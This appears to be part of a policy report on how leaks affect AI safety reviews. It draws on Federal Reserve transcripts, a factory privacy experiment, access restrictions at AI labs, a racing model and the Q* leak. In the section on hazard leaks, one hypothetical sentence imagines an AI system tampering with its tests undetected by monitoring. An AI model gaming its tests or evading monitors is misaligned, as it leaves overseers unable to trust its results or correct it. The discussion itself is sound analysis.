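The best evidence on the second step comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the committee's chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept written transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and later agreed to do the same for future meetings. Members had spoken privately before the change, but afterwards they assumed the public would eventually read every word. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

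Meade (2005) found that committee members under Greenspan officially dissented only 7.5% of the time, but voiced disagreement about short-term interest rates about 30% of the time. She mentions a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 9% in official decisions and 40% in the justices' private votes. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) found evidence that publishing the transcripts had made committee members more reluctant to voice dissent.

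*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) uses software to analyse what members said in the four years before and after the change. The table shows how members' debates about interest rates changed.

| | Average change for all members | Extra change for a member with 20 fewer years at the Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +30% | No clear difference |
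| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +45% | +78% |

Members gave longer, more scripted speeches and questioned each other less. These changes in the averages could have other causes. The economy changed over those years, and the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short remarks. The last column is better evidence because it compares newer and longer-serving members at the same meetings. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more.

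The evidence on dissent is weaker. Hansen and colleagues used the topics members discussed to estimate how likely they were to dissent from Greenspan's proposal. By this estimate, newer members became about 3 percentage points less likely to dissent, relative to experienced colleagues. The same comparison using Meade and Stasavage's record of dissent showed no statistically clear difference.

Publication also had a benefit. Earlier in the meeting, when members presented prepared views on the economy, newer members quoted more figures and covered more topics. The topics they raised also better predicted what their colleagues, including Greenspan, would discuss later. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation probably mattered more than conformity, though they do not claim that monetary policy improved. Discussing the same topics as someone is only a rough sign of having been persuaded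 by them.

The two effects can cancel out. Suppose six reviewers each have a 30% chance of noticing a flaw in a model, and anyone who notices it has an 80% chance of mentioning it. The chance that at least one of them mentions it is 81%. If fear of exposure cuts each reviewer's chance of mentioning a flaw they've noticed to 50%, the overall chance falls to 62%. If the reviewers also prepare better, so that each has a 50% chance of noticing the flaw, the overall chance rises to about 82%.

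A safety review at an AI company resembles the Federal Reserve's committee under Greenspan in that its members mainly advise the person in charge. Greenspan's colleagues could rarely get a policy through that he opposed, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises a chief executive who makes the final decision. But the Federal Reserve published nearly complete transcripts on a known schedule, while a leak may come the next day and contain a single embarrassing sentence. A tester cannot count on a leak to show how carefully they prepared, so leaks seem likely to reduce candour without improving preparation as much. However, committee members knew their words would become public, whereas a tester may think a leak is unlikely.

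The Bank of England gets some of the benefits of both private debate and a public record. Its rate-setting committee debates freely on the first day of a meeting, and on the second day members read out prepared explanations of their positions. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting. An AI company could let its reviewers argue in private, then have each write a signed recommendation that the board and outside auditors can read.

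If a company provides no private space for discussion, people may create their own. Ilya Sutskever sent OpenAI's directors a disappearing email, which guarded against a leak but also made it harder for others to check what he had written.

### Privacy on a factory floor

People can also work less well when their own managers are watching. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a mobile phone factory in China where managers could see every production line from across the floor. He had three students take jobs there as ordinary workers. Their colleagues taught them quicker ways to do the work, but told them to stop using these whenever a manager came near. The workers were not paid by the piece, so they had no financial reason to work faster. They hid the quicker methods because explaining them took time and could get them into trouble.

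Bernstein then put curtains around two randomly chosen lines for five months. Each line had a day and a night shift, so the curtains covered 4 of 32 groups of workers. Average output on the curtained lines rose from 216 to 240 working devices an hour, while output on the other lines stayed at about 218. The night shift thought the curtain was there for something the day shift was doing, so its improvement was probably not a response to being studied. Workers said they could now fix small problems as they arose, try out ideas before having to defend them, and stop wasting time hiding what they were doing.

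The experiment supports giving a safety team some room to test half-formed ideas. It is weaker evidence about leaks, because the workers were hiding their methods from managers rather than from the public. The privacy was also safe for the factory because managers could still measure output and quality electronically. An AI company has no comparable measure of the disasters its safety tests have prevented, so if a team working in private skips a test, nobody may notice until something goes wrong. Some of what the factory workers did would be alarming in a safety team. For instance, the hourly production figures they wrote on a whiteboard always matched the target, whatever the line had actually produced.

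### Fewer people who can spot an error

After a leak, a company may let fewer employees see sensitive information. This makes safety decisions worse if someone who lost access would have noticed an error that the remaining employees miss.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both restricted access in this way, though leaks were not the only reason. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", which limits how many employees know about sensitive algorithms and new products. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues admitted to the project. OpenAI also kept some technology on computers with no internet connection and used fingerprint scans to control access to parts of its offices. According to the newspaper, it sped up these measures after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a competing model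 in January 2025, which OpenAI alleged had copied its own.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that the company shares each of its methods for making training more efficient only with people who need to know it. Few people could therefore leak them all. He compared this to how intelligence agencies divide up their secrets.

Both companies were protecting valuable technology, and would have had reason to do so even if no employee had ever spoken to a reporter. OpenAI's measures were mainly a response to espionage, so it would be unfair to blame them on whistleblowers. It would be stronger evidence of a reaction to leaks if a company stopped its staff from reading test results or incident reports after an embarrassing article, because such documents are usually less useful to a thief than a training method is.

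Secrecy meant to stop spies can still make dangers harder to spot. A tester who is not allowed to know how a model was trained may not know which tests it needs. Similarly, the managers who turned down military pictures of *Columbia* lacked the clearance to know what the pictures could show, although that secrecy had nothing to do with leaks from NASA.

The effect on safety depends on who keeps access. Suppose 200 employees can read a test report, and each has a 2% chance of spotting an error in it. Suppose also, as before, that each discloses the report at a rate of one in a thousand a year, which is an invented figure.

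| Who can read the report | Chance that somebody spots the error | Chance of a disclosure within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 employees | 98% | 18% |
| 20 of them, chosen at random | 33% | 2% |
| 20 experts, each with a 10% chance of spotting it | 88% | 2% |

If the company chooses the 20 at random, it becomes much worse at finding errors. If it chooses the people who know most about the tests, it becomes only slightly worse. The drop would be larger if those experts all worked on the same team, because they would tend to overlook the same things. A company worried about leaks could therefore keep its training methods secret from most staff while giving safety staff from other projects access to the test results.

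Tightening access after a leak is also the company's choice. An employee considering going to a reporter may reasonably expect it, but the executives are responsible if they shut out the people who check the tests.

### Telling rivals how close the race is

A leak about what a new model can do may lead another company to cut corners on safety to catch up. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out a mathematical version of this argument in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

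In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

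The result depends on what the teams know. The following example applies the model to two teams with an e of 1, whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

When neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each does best by choosing full safety if the other does too. Cutting safety to 0.9 would raise a team's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but 10% of its victories would end in disaster, so its chance of winning safely would fall from 50% to about 49%.

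If a team knows only its own capability, it does best by setting its safety level to half that capability. A weak team cuts safety the most because it needs the extra speed. The winner's average capability is 4/3, so its average safety is 2/3 and the chance of a disaster is one in three.

When both capabilities are known, the leader has to worry about a rival that gives up safety altogether. With a lead of 0.3, it can afford a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of a disaster is 70%. With a lead of 1 or more, it can choose full safety and still win. More generally, the leader chooses

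s = lead / e, up to a maximum of 1

because the trailing team would rather let a careful leader win than overtake it with a much more dangerous system. Halving e to 0.5 lowers the average chance of a disaster in the last row from 42% to 23%.

A leak about a rival's capability corresponds to moving from the second row to the third, which raises the risk by 9 percentage points. Most of the risk in the example comes from teams learning their own capability by testing their models. A leak can also lower the risk if it shows that the leader is far ahead.

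These results depend on some strong assumptions:

- Safety always slows a team down. In reality, some safety work makes a model more useful, and companies may delay a launch to avoid bad publicity.
- The race happens once and has one winner. AI companies release models every few months, and can respond to a competitor's mistakes.
- The teams cannot make agreements with each other. If they could, knowing each other's capabilities might help them check that everyone was keeping to the terms.
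- The teams know exactly how much safety reduces the risk.

The model also leaves out leaks that give away a method. If the trailing team copied a training technique and the lead shrank from 0.8 to 0.3, the chance of a disaster would rise from 20% to 70%. A leaked method could therefore do much more harm than a leaked test score. But AI companies announce most of their capabilities themselves when they launch a product, so a leak a few weeks earlier may change little.

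A leak about a hazard differs from a leak about a capability. Suppose a leak reveals that a company's monitoring failed to detect an AI system tampering with its tests. Competitors learn nothing about how to build a stronger system, but they may check whether their own monitoring has the same weakness. The last assumption in the list rules out this kind of learning, because in the model no team ever discovers that cutting corners is more dangerous than it thought.

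Some information is useful to both the public and competitors. If an employee reveals that a model can break into well-defended computer systems, the public learns of the danger, but competitors also learn what is now possible. The employee can often leave out the model's scores and how the company trained it, because a recipient does not need these to see that the safeguards failed. A regulator may need the full details, but can usually keep them confidential.

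### The letter about Q*

A partial or mistaken leak can also lead people outside the company to spend their time on the wrong problem. They cannot easily correct the mistake because they do not know who the source was or what else the source knew.

On 22 November 2023, the day after OpenAI agreed to bring back Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board before his dismissal. Reuters had not been able to see the letter, but two unnamed people said it warned of a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity. They described the letter as one factor in a longer list of the board's grievances. Reuters also connected the story with a project called Q*, which some people at OpenAI thought could be a breakthrough on the way to artificial general intelligence. Q* could reportedly solve mathematical problems at the level of a schoolchild.

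The Verge then published a conflicting account from an unnamed person, who said that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that the company's research progress had played no part in Altman's dismissal. When The Verge asked Altman about Q* the following week, he declined to comment on what he called an "unfortunate leak". His reply suggests that the project was real, but not that the letter reached the board or that the discovery was dangerous.

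The story depends on several claims that readers can easily mistake for one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the researchers wrote the letter, a 60% chance that the board received it if they did, and a 40% chance that it influenced the dismissal if the board received it. The chance that all three are true is then about 19%. So even if the letter probably existed, it may not explain why the directors acted.

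The later review and testimony point to distrust of Altman rather than worries about a model. They do not rule out that the letter played a part, but an outsider trying to understand the episode would have learned more by asking whether the directors could rely on what Altman told them.

People spent days guessing what Q* might be. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told his followers to ignore a "deluge of complete nonsense" about it. He thought it was probably an attempt to get language models to plan, which he said nearly every leading laboratory was working on. If he was right, competitors learned little from the leak, although it alarmed a lot of people.

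Misdirected attention does the most harm when investigators are scarce. Suppose a regulator can carry out four investigations a year, and each ordinary lead has a 30% chance of revealing a serious problem. It would expect to find 1.2 problems a year. If public pressure makes it spend three-quarters of its time on a leaked story with a 10% chance of being true, that falls to 0.4. False alarms reported in confidence also waste time, but the regulator can drop a weak lead more easily when the public isn't watching.

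A company and its board can make a rumour worse by saying too little. OpenAI's board gave almost no reasons for the dismissal, and the Q* story became a substitute explanation. If the directors had explained their reasons and said whether they had received a letter, the leak would have been less likely to mislead people. Sometimes a company cannot explain a decision without revealing a confidential method, but a board could say that its decision did not concern a model without describing one.

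### Which harms depend on publication

Some of these harms can happen even if the information never reaches the press.

| Harm | Internal report | Confidential report to a regulator | Leak that a journalist publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People become less candid | Yes, if they fear that managers will punish them | Yes, if they fear an investigation | Yes, and they may fear public embarrassment too |
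| The company restricts access | Possible, but nothing has left the company | Possible, if the company finds out | More likely |
| Competitors learn about capabilities or methods | No | No, unless the regulator discloses them | Yes, if the article includes them |
| A false or partial alarm misdirects attention | Yes, within the company | Yes, at the regulator | Yes, among the public as well |

Only the harm from informing competitors depends on publication, and a confidential report can still cause it if someone later leaks it. The factory workers hid their methods even though no journalists were involved, and a tester may leave a doubt out of a review because the team lead will read it. A company that wants candid reviews therefore has to protect people who write unwelcome things, even if it never has another leak.

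Restricted access is harder to attribute to leaks alone, because internal reports can also lead to it. An executive annoyed by an internal report can exclude the person who made it from later meetings, which leaves fewer people to spot errors. But the executive has less reason to exclude everyone else, since the report went where the company wanted it to go. A report to a regulator falls in between, because some companies may treat it as a leak even when the law protects it.

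The recipient of a confidential report can correct a false alarm more easily than a newspaper reader can. OpenAI's compliance team can ask an anonymous tester which runs showed the problem and whether another test covered it. A regulator can ask for the original logs. Newspaper readers can do neither, and a journalist may have to withhold details that would settle the matter because they would expose the source. Employees who fear retaliation may still have good reason to choose a journalist, but they could reduce the risk of a misleading story by sharing the full test result, including any parts that weaken their case.
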